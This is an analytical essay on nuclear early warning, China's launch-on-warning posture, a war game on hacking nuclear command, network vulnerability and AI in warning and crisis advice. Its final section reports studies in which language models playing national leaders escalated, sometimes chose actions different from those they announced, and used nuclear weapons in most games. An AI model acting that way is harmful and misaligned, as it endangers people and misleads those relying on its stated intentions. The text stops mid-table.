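A rough timeline suggests that Chinese leaders would have little time to decide. Suppose an American land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a Chinese radar detects the warhead 4,000 kilometres away, travelling at 7 kilometres a second. The satellite alert would come about 26 minutes before impact, but the radar could not confirm it until about nine and a half minutes before. If launching took five minutes, the figure used in one American estimate for the United States, Xi would have four or five minutes to decide after confirmation.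 He could have over 20 minutes if he was willing to act on the satellite warning alone.

Submarines would give China another way to keep a secure second strike without having to launch quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 China fired a missile, probably a JL-2, from a submarine to a point in the Pacific more than 7,200 kilometres away. A missile with that range, fired from waters near China, could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes China has already replaced the JL-2s on its submarines with longer-range JL-3s. But Talmadge considers China's missile submarines vulnerable to the US Navy, and Zhang also thinks the sea force has limits. For now, China can't rely on submarines as heavily as the United States does.

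### How China might check an alarm

In 2021 a Chinese expert writing in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, used the Cold War false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation, which collected these statements in April 2026, thinks China is unlikely to run an automatic system like the one described in North Korea's law. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

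Keeping a human in control still leaves open how much evidence that person needs before ordering a launch. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China probably lacks the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. It found that Chinese military researchers mostly look for technical ways to reduce false alarms, such as comparing several radar scans or studying what causes false readings from infrared satellites, and rarely propose rules that would slow a response. One missile-force research director won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one.

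Korda draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If Chinese radars can confirm what the satellites detect, he writes, the system seems to work like the American and Russian ones. But the Pentagon says only that the radars can provide this confirmation, not that Chinese officers must wait for it. The Jamestown Foundation's evidence is also indirect, because a secret nuclear launch rule would probably not appear in an engineering journal. Outsiders therefore know that China is building the equipment for a two-sensor check, but not whether it requires one.

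The Jamestown Foundation is particularly worried about sensor fusion, in which software merges data from satellites and radars into a single assessment. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will use the merged data to tell real attacks from false alarms, giving leaders more time. Fusion can filter out noise and keep working if one sensor fails, but it can also hide disagreement between sensors.

The invented sensors from the earlier illustration show how. Each catches 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours, so an alarm from the satellite is 9,900 times as likely during a real attack as without one. If a working radar detects nothing, that figure falls by a factor of about 100, to 99. Suppose there is a war and leaders already think there is a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear attack has begun. Combining that estimate with the data from both sensors gives a 92% chance that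 the attack is real. Officers following a two-sensor rule would see that the radar had detected nothing and wait, but officers given a fused verdict might see only the 92% figure and not know that the sensors disagreed.

If the numbers are right, 92% is correct, and the two-sensor rule may waste time that China does not have. But no one can measure how often a satellite gives false alarms during a nuclear crisis, or how likely an attack was before the alarm. Someone who saw only the final 92% could not detect a mistake in either number.

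Such software might well have accepted as real the simulated attack that set off the American alarm of November 1979. Officers caught that error by checking the raw sensor data, which they could not have done if they had received only a fused result.

Launch on warning also makes China's promise of no first use less reassuring. If Beijing launched in response to a false alarm, it would start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating.

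The danger that China would mistake conventional cruise missiles for nuclear ones and launch its own nuclear weapons seems smaller. A commentator in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, argued in 2022 that nobody can tell a conventional Tomahawk cruise missile from a nuclear one in flight, which might force a country to consider using nuclear weapons first. But the Jamestown Foundation finds that Chinese military writings treat detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as a matter of air defence, not as a trigger for nuclear launch. If China acts as these writings describe, a volley of Tomahawks would not by itself lead to a nuclear launch.

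### Why is China building up?

Zhang attributes China's nuclear build-up to a change in its main enemy. Chinese leaders have always sized the nuclear force to threaten whichever country they feared most. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could hit back at Soviet cities it stopped building. The force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as the chief threat, and they settled the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks they were mainly worried that the existing force would not be able to survive an American attack and then get through American missile defences.

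Many in Washington suspect a more ambitious purpose, such as matching the American arsenal, coercing China's neighbours or preparing for a limited nuclear war. The Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly hopes that its nuclear forces will also keep the United States out of a conventional war, most obviously one over Taiwan. Beijing rejects these claims, and said in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security".

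Tong Zhao, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on types of entanglement with Acton, puts more weight on misunderstanding. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does. Both this and Zhang's account can be true. If China builds silos because it fears for its deterrent, and Washington sees them as a bid for superiority and improves its ability to destroy them, each government will think its suspicions have been confirmed.

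Bracken suggested in 2020 that the build-up might reflect Beijing's understanding of how well AI could find its missiles. But if Zhang is right, China had fixed the scale of its new force by 2016, several years before most of the recent studies of AI-assisted tracking, which counts against AI as the original cause. AI may still be a reason for China to keep building, or to rely more on launching quickly.

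| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for the survival of the force (Zhang) | Silos, warning satellites, mobile missiles and submarines | Low-yield warheads for limited strikes |
| Keeping the United States out of a regional war (Department of Defense) | Low-yield warheads, the accurate DF-26 | The repeated promise of no first use |
| A bid to match the United States (some in Washington) | More than twice as many warheads as in 2019 | Slower warhead production in 2024, and a forecast of only about 1,000 by 2030 |
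| Fear of AI-assisted tracking (Bracken) | Chinese military studies | China set the scale of the force by 2016 |

Fear for survival explains more of the build-up than any other motive, especially the parts that matter for launch on warning. A government that only wanted to coerce its neighbours would have little use for satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles. But governments can have several motives, and forces built for survival could also make Beijing bolder in a crisis over Taiwan.

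If that reading is correct, China is the best present-day example of the second and third steps of the four-step chain, much as Eisenhower's delegation was in the 1950s. The evidence for the fourth step is only indirect, because the Jamestown Foundation infers a higher risk of false alarms from how Chinese researchers want the system to work and cites no actual Chinese false alarm.

The change also makes the loss of a warning radar more dangerous. When China planned to ride out an attack, losing one would have had little effect on its ability to retaliate. Now that it has loaded silos that depend on early warning, the same loss could leave more than 100 missiles exposed. American planners who want to clear a path for aircraft, as in Talmadge's scenario, would have to know which of the Chinese radars that detect bombers also detect nuclear missiles.

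## A war game on hacking nuclear command systems

An enemy that broke into the network carrying data from China's new warning radars might be able to blind them without bombing them. Every nuclear state faces some version of this problem. But there is no public record of a cyberattack disrupting nuclear command and control, so nobody can study how leaders respond to one. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) instead uses a war game, run over two years with 580 players in 115 teams.

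### Two countries and a software flaw

Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equally strong nuclear and conventional forces. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, sends in security forces and threatens to defend its gains by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Each team wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players then explained their choices in a survey.

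Each team also received two cards. One showed whether the team had an exploit, meaning a way to use a software flaw to get into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. The other showed whether Our State's system had a vulnerability that Other State could exploit in the same way. The cards described the two attacks in nearly identical wording. Each attack would probably work, for an unknown length of time, and the victim might eventually find out who was responsible. Teams received the cards at random, so some had only an exploit, some only a vulnerability, some both and some neither.

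The game tested three ideas. Vulnerable teams might strike first for fear of losing their weapons, or they might hold back because they could not be sure the weapons would work. The danger might instead come from the teams with an exploit, if it made them overconfident.

### Overconfident attackers

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
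|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half that share | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of all teams did, and all of them had an exploit. The teams with only a vulnerability had the best reason to fear losing their weapons, but they were the least likely to put their forces on alert in the second scenario. About half of the players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. One said the team did not think its weapons would launch.

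This supports Kroenig and Massa's main objection to entanglement theory, that "use it or lose it" poorly describes how people decide. Even among the teams that used nuclear weapons, none cited fear of the vulnerability as the reason in their response plans. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the cabinet.

Players were much less cautious about hacking. In the second scenario, more than 30% of the teams that had not been given an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players considered a cyberattack less escalatory than an air strike because it was hidden and the victim might not know whom to blame.

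In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans that described an attack on Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking alone, 19 combined hacking with air strikes or other physical attacks, and four planned physical attacks alone. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that a cyberattack on nuclear command would at best be a "pause button" and not a "kill switch", because the victim would find other ways to send its orders. An attacker who expects only a pause therefore has a military reason to combine hacking with physical attacks, so as to bomb the missiles before the pause ends.

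### Vulnerable teams gave up control

Vulnerability was still dangerous because, according to Schneider and colleagues, many teams responded to it by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or making launch automatic. In the milder first scenario, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about the order. Another team wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

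These plans, which the players came up with in an afternoon, resemble North Korea's 2022 law. They support the claim that fear of hacking alone can lead a government to delegate, since nobody had yet attacked the teams' command systems. It is harder to know how common this reaction would be, because the published text quotes individual plans without giving a percentage.

Acton describes how such delegation could go further than Eisenhower's. If leaders don't trust electronic communications, they may give launch authority to officers who can pass on an order without using electronics. There are many more of these officers than senior commanders. A government might also remove the coded locks from its warheads, for fear that a hacker could use the locks to block a legitimate launch.

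### What a game without an opponent can show

The differences in nuclear use come from only a few teams. If the 115 teams were split evenly, each group had fewer than 30, so 21% is about six teams and 11% about three. That gap could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is stronger evidence, because all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, each of those teams would have had an even chance of having one, and the chance that all nine did would be about 1 in 500.

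The cards also described a much better exploit than any government is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues did this on purpose, because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely affect behaviour and they wanted to know whether even a very powerful one would. The game therefore shows how people behave when they believe such a weapon exists, but provides little evidence of how often governments would have one.

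Players tend to take these games seriously, but they aren't risking their own cities. Only about 16% of the players had nuclear expertise, though this matters less for the results on hacking, because the nuclear and cyber experts used the exploit too. Players also don't react to every new technology on a card. In the 2023 crisis games described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, experienced national security professionals were given different information about how much a rival relied on AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy.

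The game's most important limit is that no one played Other State, so teams made one plan per scenario and never saw a response. A team could hack the enemy's nuclear command without facing a reaction from an enemy president whose screens had just gone blank. A vulnerable team knew about the flaw but never had to make a decision during an attack. The exploit also explicitly targeted nuclear command, so the game did not test whether a victim would misread an attack on a dual-use system.

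The game is therefore fairly good evidence for part of the third step of the four-step chain, the move to pre-delegation, and for the willingness to attack that precedes the first step. The second step was partly built into the scenario, and the game could not measure the fourth. Schneider has since run a follow-up that comes closer to the question of shared systems. The Hoover Institution's archive record for *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes a two-move game that varied the structure of the players' early-warning networks, but the record does not include results.

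### Spying that looks like an attack

A government that finds foreign code in its command network may not know whether it has been attacked, as Russian officers did when Ukrainian drones hit the radar at Armavir. Acton points out that it can take a long time to work out whether the code only copies data or can also do damage, and a crisis may not leave enough time for the analysis. Even if analysts decide that the code is only for spying, whoever planted it could use the same flaw to install something more harmful.

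The spying may even be defensive, because each side in a crisis badly wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and the other's networks are a very good source of evidence. But a government that discovers the intruder learns that its defences have failed, and it may worry that the stolen data include the locations of its mobile missiles. China or Russia might then expect a disarming strike, while the United States might expect the enemy to use a nuclear weapon.

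*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) compares the views of American and Chinese leaders, and how each country organises its hackers, to assess whether this could happen between the two. It concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed", a modest finding but a reasonable one given how secret the subject is.

Acton describes two other ways the same mistake could happen. Code meant for a conventional military network may spread by accident into a nuclear one, particularly if the two share equipment. A government may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that the government had assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel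 and the United States.

Officers could also mistake an ordinary malfunction for a cyberattack. A missile strike leaves a crater, but a good cyberattack can look like a computer fault. During a war with a skilled enemy, officers would have to consider sabotage even if the real cause was a faulty chip, like the one that failed in June 1980.

### An advantage that nobody can reveal

Nuclear weapons deter partly because governments can reveal them to an enemy, who can do little to stop a missile even after learning its location and range. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains that hacking lacks this advantage, because an attacker who describes an exploit in enough detail to be believed also shows the victim what to repair. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took years to develop, but engineers fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

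Gartzke and Lindsay are more worried about a government that doesn't discover an attack on its nuclear command system than about one that discovers it and panics, which is what most writers worry about. A government that might have made concessions if it had known its system was compromised will instead go on making nuclear threats that it can no longer carry out, while its opponent sees no reason to give way.

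Simple bargaining arithmetic shows how this could lead to war. The numbers are invented. Suppose two states are arguing over territory worth 1 to each, and suffering a nuclear attack would cost either of them 100. One has a secret exploit, which it thinks will let it attack and take the territory with only a small chance, r, that the victim retaliates. To the attacker, the expected value of war is:

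1 − 100r

If r is 0.5%, war is worth 0.5 to the attacker, so it will reject any deal that gives it less than half of the territory. But the victim believes that retaliation is practically certain and that war would therefore be worth about −99 to the attacker, so it sees no need to offer more than a tiny share. The attacker goes to war, even though both sides would have preferred a compromise. The attacker could have got better terms by revealing the exploit, but the victim would then have repaired the flaw and withdrawn the offer.

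The formula also implies that war has a negative value unless r is below 1%, so the attacker needs to be more than 99% sure that the exploit and any accompanying strikes will work. A "high probability of success", the phrase on the war game's cards, isn't nearly enough. Teams that attacked in the second scenario had another motive, because they already feared that Other State would strike first, but some were probably overconfident too.

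Secrecy can also cause trouble inside a government. Lindsay notes in *Digital Strangelove* that such plans are so highly classified that the people involved find it hard to coordinate. A diplomat might try to reassure a rival without knowing that colleagues had just broken into its command system.

### Schneider's theory of networks

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the war game, argues that the danger of a cyberattack depends less on the particular flaw it exploits than on the structure of the network. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the pathways between them. If it has many small nodes and many pathways, an attacker can knock out many of the nodes and the rest can still communicate. But if most of the traffic goes through a few large hubs, losing one or two may bring down the whole network.

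States still have good reasons to build hubs. A network with a few hubs is cheaper and faster, and it makes unauthorized launch orders easier to prevent. This tradeoff is another form of the always-never dilemma.

Schneider classifies networks by their shape and by whether they are entangled, and predicts a different danger for each combination. She distinguishes inadvertent use from deliberate use, in which a state chooses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy, and from accidental use, in which nobody has decided to use them.

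| | A few large hubs, few pathways | Many small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional networks entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Nuclear and conventional networks separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

The satellites Acton describes are few and dual-use, so they belong in the top left of the table. Separating the nuclear and conventional networks would remove the conventional reason for attacking the nuclear one. But Schneider thinks that if the nuclear network still depended on a few hubs, an enemy planning a first strike would know which ones to hit and could be confident about the result. This fits Kroenig and Massa's suggestion that entanglement can make attackers more careful.

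In the top right, thousands of sensors do both jobs, so no single one is worth attacking, but the whole system becomes so complicated that its operators may not understand how it fails. Scott Sagan made a similar argument about backups.

Schneider derives the table's hypotheses from general research on networks, and no one has tested them by comparing the nuclear networks of different states. Real systems also fit several of the table's categories at once. She describes modern American warning, for example, as combining many sensors with a few centres that process their data.

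### Why false data may be worse than a blank screen

Schneider ranks attacks that corrupt data as more dangerous than attacks that disable systems, partly because disabling them is difficult. The sensors are so varied that an attacker would need a separate exploit for each kind. The processing centres have backup power and manual alternatives, so an attacker could probably disable one only briefly. Changing some of the data may be easier, and it may do more harm because nobody notices.

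The rest of her reason concerns trust. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, she recalls watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack as a young Air Force lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s. When a track seemed to head south, a more experienced colleague told her to ignore it, because only a few sensors were working at that time of day and they often made that kind of error. She could distrust one part of the picture and believe the rest. With today's mass of sensors and software, she thinks she would have to "either believe everything" or "believe nothing".

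In the earlier example with two sensors, officers who know that a sensor is dead can allow for it. But if a hacker is feeding them false readings, they will mistake the sensor for a working, independent check. Stuxnet did something like this on a small scale when it sent reassuring readings to the operators of the Iranian plant while the centrifuges were breaking.

It is less clear that officers who distrust all their data will launch by mistake. Petrov did not report an attack partly because he distrusted his satellites. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* itself says that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber problem. Schneider answers that governments that fear hacking may already have raised alert levels and delegated launch authority, and then even a small amount of bad data could cause an accident. If she is right,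 false data are most dangerous to a state that has taken the third step of the chain and much less dangerous to one that is prepared to ride out an attack.

### Most cyberattacks have not escalated anything

The strongest evidence against all these fears is the record of actual cyber operations. States hack each other constantly, and it hardly ever leads to violence. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* describes this as one of the main findings of decades of research, along with the fact that predicted cyber catastrophes haven't happened. Schneider's own review of cyber incident databases, hacking during conventional wars, war games and surveys found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. Some of the evidence suggests that hacking calms a crisis by giving leaders an option short of force.

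Researchers have several explanations for why cyber operations have not been escalatory. The physical damage is usually small and temporary, and a hacked computer makes people less angry than a bombed building. Exploits are also hard to build and keep, so they are poorly suited to making threats. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that cyber operations had not been escalatory but warned that this might not last. It argued that hacking had mostly been done by spies seeking long-term access, and that the first Trump administration's more aggressive policies would shift more of it to the military.

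Schneider tries to reconcile this record with the warnings about nuclear war. Most hacking has hit large, scattered networks, where the attacker could not be sure of the result and the victim did not lose much. That uncertainty makes people hesitate. An attacker could be much more confident of crippling a nuclear network with a few vital hubs. In the interview she said she had expected uncertainty to be the main route to war, but had become "more and more convinced" that certainty about an enemy's weak points was more dangerous. Her article puts more weight on inadvertent and accidental use, so she may still be changing her mind.

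The explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that players who were unsure whether their own weapons would work held back, while those who trusted their exploit attacked. But it doesn't easily explain why players trusted the exploit. The cards didn't describe hubs or pathways, and they used the same cautious language for the exploit as for the vulnerability. Some teams even invented an exploit with no information about the enemy's network, so their confidence can't have come from the network's structure. If real leaders are similar, a more resilient network will deter attacks only if the enemy knows about it and believes it is more resilient.

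The peaceful record of hacking has the same gap as the record of wars that stayed conventional. It includes thousands of cases of espionage and petty sabotage, but no known attempt to disable a nuclear command system during a war. It is good evidence that hacking in general is not very provocative, but it doesn't show that a president would react calmly to losing contact with the missile submarines.

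### Has AI made these attacks easier?

Much of the reassurance assumes that such attacks are slow and hard. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thought most nuclear states had some ability to get into a rival's command system, but stressed that doing this remotely would be hard in practice. In 2026 Schneider still judged that tampering with weapons through their components would take many years of planning.

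By late 2026 the best AI systems could find serious flaws in widely used software and work on long programming tasks with little help. This made the part of hacking that once needed a team of rare specialists faster and cheaper. Other parts have changed less. Nuclear networks are often isolated from the internet and use equipment that exists nowhere else, so an attacker needs secret information about them that an AI system can't work out from public code. Acton also points out that an attacker can't test an exploit on the real target without risking discovery.

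Backups make the attacker's job harder still. Suppose a state can send launch orders through five completely different systems, and an attacker has a 10% chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all five is 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the chance for each system to 50%, the chance for all five is still only about 3%. But if all five depend on the same piece of software, a single flaw may be enough to disable them all, which would raise that chance to 50%. AI therefore adds most to the danger where a state has bought the same components for every system to save money.

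Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws first. In the long run this may favour them, although the antiquated parts of command systems are probably slow to repair. In a crisis, however, it could encourage an attack, because an attacker who expects the victim's software to find a flaw within days has a reason to exploit it now. This "use it or lose it" pressure may apply more to exploits than to nuclear weapons.

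AI may affect people's judgement as much as their ability to attack. Schneider said in the Texas National Security Review interview that chatbots tend to make users feel confident, and she worries about misplaced certainty in an attacker or in an officer looking at corrupted data. A victim may also overestimate what an enemy's AI can do. Acton argued in 2020 that a government could wrongly conclude that it was under attack simply because it believed its opponent was very skilled. That belief is easier to hold in 2026. The assumption that attacks on nuclear command are slow and hard is therefore weaker than it was, mainly for states with few backups. Fear of such attacks has probably grown faster than the ability to carry them out.

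### Data centres as targets

Schneider worries most about the hubs that process warning data. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that sensors used to report to separate nuclear and conventional users, but their data increasingly flow to the same large facilities, where software combines the data and sends each user the relevant parts. This lets the system keep working when it loses some sensors, but it also concentrates much of the data and processing in a few places.

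Such a centre also helps to find ships and aircraft, so an attack on it could play out like Acton's satellite scenario, and a centre may be easier to reach than a satellite. Copying the data to several centres, as commercial cloud companies already do, would help, but it would cost more and give hackers more places to get in.

Some strategists have proposed threatening data centres for a different reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that if one country seemed about to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They could start with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres, and fear of this would discourage any country from trying to build such AI. They called the idea mutual assured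 AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and suggested building the centres far from cities.

Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is a problem for this proposal, because a threat of secret sabotage is hard to make convincing without revealing the secret. Missile strikes are easier to threaten, because a rival who learns of the threat can't protect a building from missiles with a software update. But the target would be on the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and if the building also processed data from warning satellites, officers could lose those data just as missiles were landing. Keeping AI development and nuclear warning in separate buildings, and telling rivals which was which, would make that loss less likely. However, an enemy planning a disarming strike would then know which building to hit first.

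## AI in early warning and crisis advice

Software in these data centres filters signals before they reach a warning officer, and a growing share of it is AI. Governments could use AI to sort sensor data, to advise the people who decide whether to launch, and to carry out their orders.

### Sorting, advising and executing

The oldest use of AI in early warning and crisis advice is sorting sensor data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how missile-warning software follows fixed rules to detect a launch, estimate the missile's path and pass the result to an operator to check. Nuclear planners have long preferred programs like this because the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can inspect how it was produced. Newer tools, such as NORAD's Pathfinder, are less rigid. Pathfinder merges data from more than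 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be in separate systems.

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to bid for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports into missile alerts, each with a confidence score. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the alerts should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. They could go to an analyst or straight into an automated system. The request is for missile defence, not nuclear command, but the two rely on some of the same satellites.

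American commanders already use AI for advice in conventional war. It supported intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concern about how much power such software should have. For nuclear decisions, the public evidence is mostly about intentions. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture". Six months later, retired lieutenant general Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but Cotton's testimony suggests that this claim was too strong.

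Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states have promised human control in some form. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens the kind of automatic strike that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. The American promise is broader than most because it covers the information a president receives as well as the launch. But a person in the loop can still see only the software's conclusion.

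Much less is public about the other nuclear states. Chinese researchers hope to use AI in early warning, but their hopes do not show what China has installed. Israel has used a system called Gospel to turn battlefield data into tactical recommendations, so at least one other nuclear-armed state uses AI advice in conventional war.

### How the errors arise

Machine-learning software needs examples, but there are no nuclear missile attacks for it to learn from. Tests, space flights and conventional wars provide many examples of missile and rocket launches, so a program can learn to recognise a launch. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a real threat is a different task, which depends on the political and military situation.

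It would also be hard to prove that such a program worked. The program would have to catch 299 attacks in a row to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that it catches at least 99% of them. It would have to run for about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, without a false alarm to show that it gives fewer than one in 10,000 hours. The second test is feasible in peacetime, but it would not show how the program behaves in a war, when many missiles are in flight and some of the sensors are damaged. Engineers can test the program on simulated attacks, but these include only the situations that the simulation's designers thought of.

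An enemy may also supply false data. Shanahan warns of fabricated video or audio of political and military leaders, and of disinformation tailored to distort the signs that analysts watch for before a war. If one program passes a mistaken conclusion to another without the details that could have exposed the mistake, the error may spread through the system.

The Pentagon's confidence scores are also a problem because nobody can check them for nuclear attacks. A score of 90% is accurate if about 90 of every 100 alerts with that score turn out to be real. Anyone can test weather forecasts this way within a few months. Without such a test, an overconfident warning program would look the same as an accurate one until people had to rely on it.

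People are supposed to catch these errors, but they tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are short of time and under stress. Researchers call this automation bias. A calculation with invented numbers shows why better software may not help. Suppose a program's assessments are wrong once in 1,000 cases, and officers who check the raw data catch 90% of the mistakes. One mistake then gets through in every 10,000 cases. A new program is wrong only once in 5,000 cases, but officers trust it so much that they catch only 10% of its mistakes. About one mistake now gets through in every 5,600 cases, which is nearly twice as many as before, even though the software makes one-fifth as many mistakes.

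In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alarm to be false, partly because the satellite warning system was new. An officer whose software had given no false alarms in ten years would have less reason to doubt one.

### When conventional software shapes a nuclear decision

A government could keep AI out of nuclear command and still rely on it when making nuclear decisions. Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and an American AI program is searching for missile launchers that threaten American ships. It reports that a DF-26 brigade has left its base. An analyst includes the report in a summary of the naval campaign. A second program, which estimates how likely China is to use nuclear weapons, raises its estimate because of the same report. The president then hears two warnings that seem independent, but both come from the same AI reading of a single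 satellite image.

AI can cause entanglement through information, even without an attack. Shanahan worries most that the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. His concern covers both image-recognition software and the chatbots that staff use to draft analysis. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

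Some of the mixing is deliberate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that Cotton told a 2024 conference that AI and data tools could help fuse nuclear and conventional operations, which he saw as a way to strengthen deterrence. He also called for research into the errors that might cascade through such a system. Schneider would probably classify this kind of system as entangled in her table.

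The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical magazine article from June 2026, describes a more aggressive use. The Pentagon uses the term "left of launch" for stopping enemy missiles before they take off, by hacking, sabotage or air strikes. According to the article, the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict a launch and choose what to hit. If so, a false prediction could lead to an attack on nuclear forces when no missile is in the air. Radar, the usual safeguard, would not help, because it can confirm that a missile is flying but not that someone is about to fire one. The article is alarmist in tone and gives little detail on how far these systems have been developed, but its reasoning is sound.

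Agahi uses the Iran war to show what can go wrong when targeting speeds up. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. Faster targeting leaves less time to find errors in that intelligence, but the strike is not clear evidence that AI makes such errors more common, since planners acted on bad intelligence long before AI.

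### The case for better warning software

AI might also make a launch by mistake less likely, and Agahi describes several ways it could do so. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. A program could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or check the sensors for odd readings that suggest a fault.

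The most valuable use of AI in early warning may be to tell officers which sensors to trust. Officers who do not know that an enemy has destroyed a sensor may take the lack of warnings from it to mean that no missiles are coming. They may also believe a broken sensor that falsely reports missiles. Software that reliably identified which sensors were working would help prevent both mistakes, and would be most useful just after an attack on the warning system.

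Better software could also save time. A program connected to the sensors could have exposed the false alarm of November 1979 in seconds rather than minutes, provided it reported that the sensors contradicted the warning instead of combining the conflicting data into one score. A few extra minutes would be a large gain for a president with ten minutes to decide. But software can't speed up detection by a radar that has to wait for a warhead to come over its horizon.

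Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but thinks the danger of speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweighs the benefits. The effect depends largely on how governments use the minutes AI saves. A president could spend them checking whether the alarm is real, or the military could come to expect a faster decision. Cotton's use of the word "accelerate" is discouraging, though he also promised that AI would stay subordinate to people.

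### Language models as wartime leaders

No experiment has put AI into a real warning centre, but researchers have tested what language models would do in a nuclear crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had several models run invented nations in war games. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, which Schneider co-wrote, compared models with national security experts in a game about a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's.

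Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

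At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table covers each model's 14 appearances as a leader, but the wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
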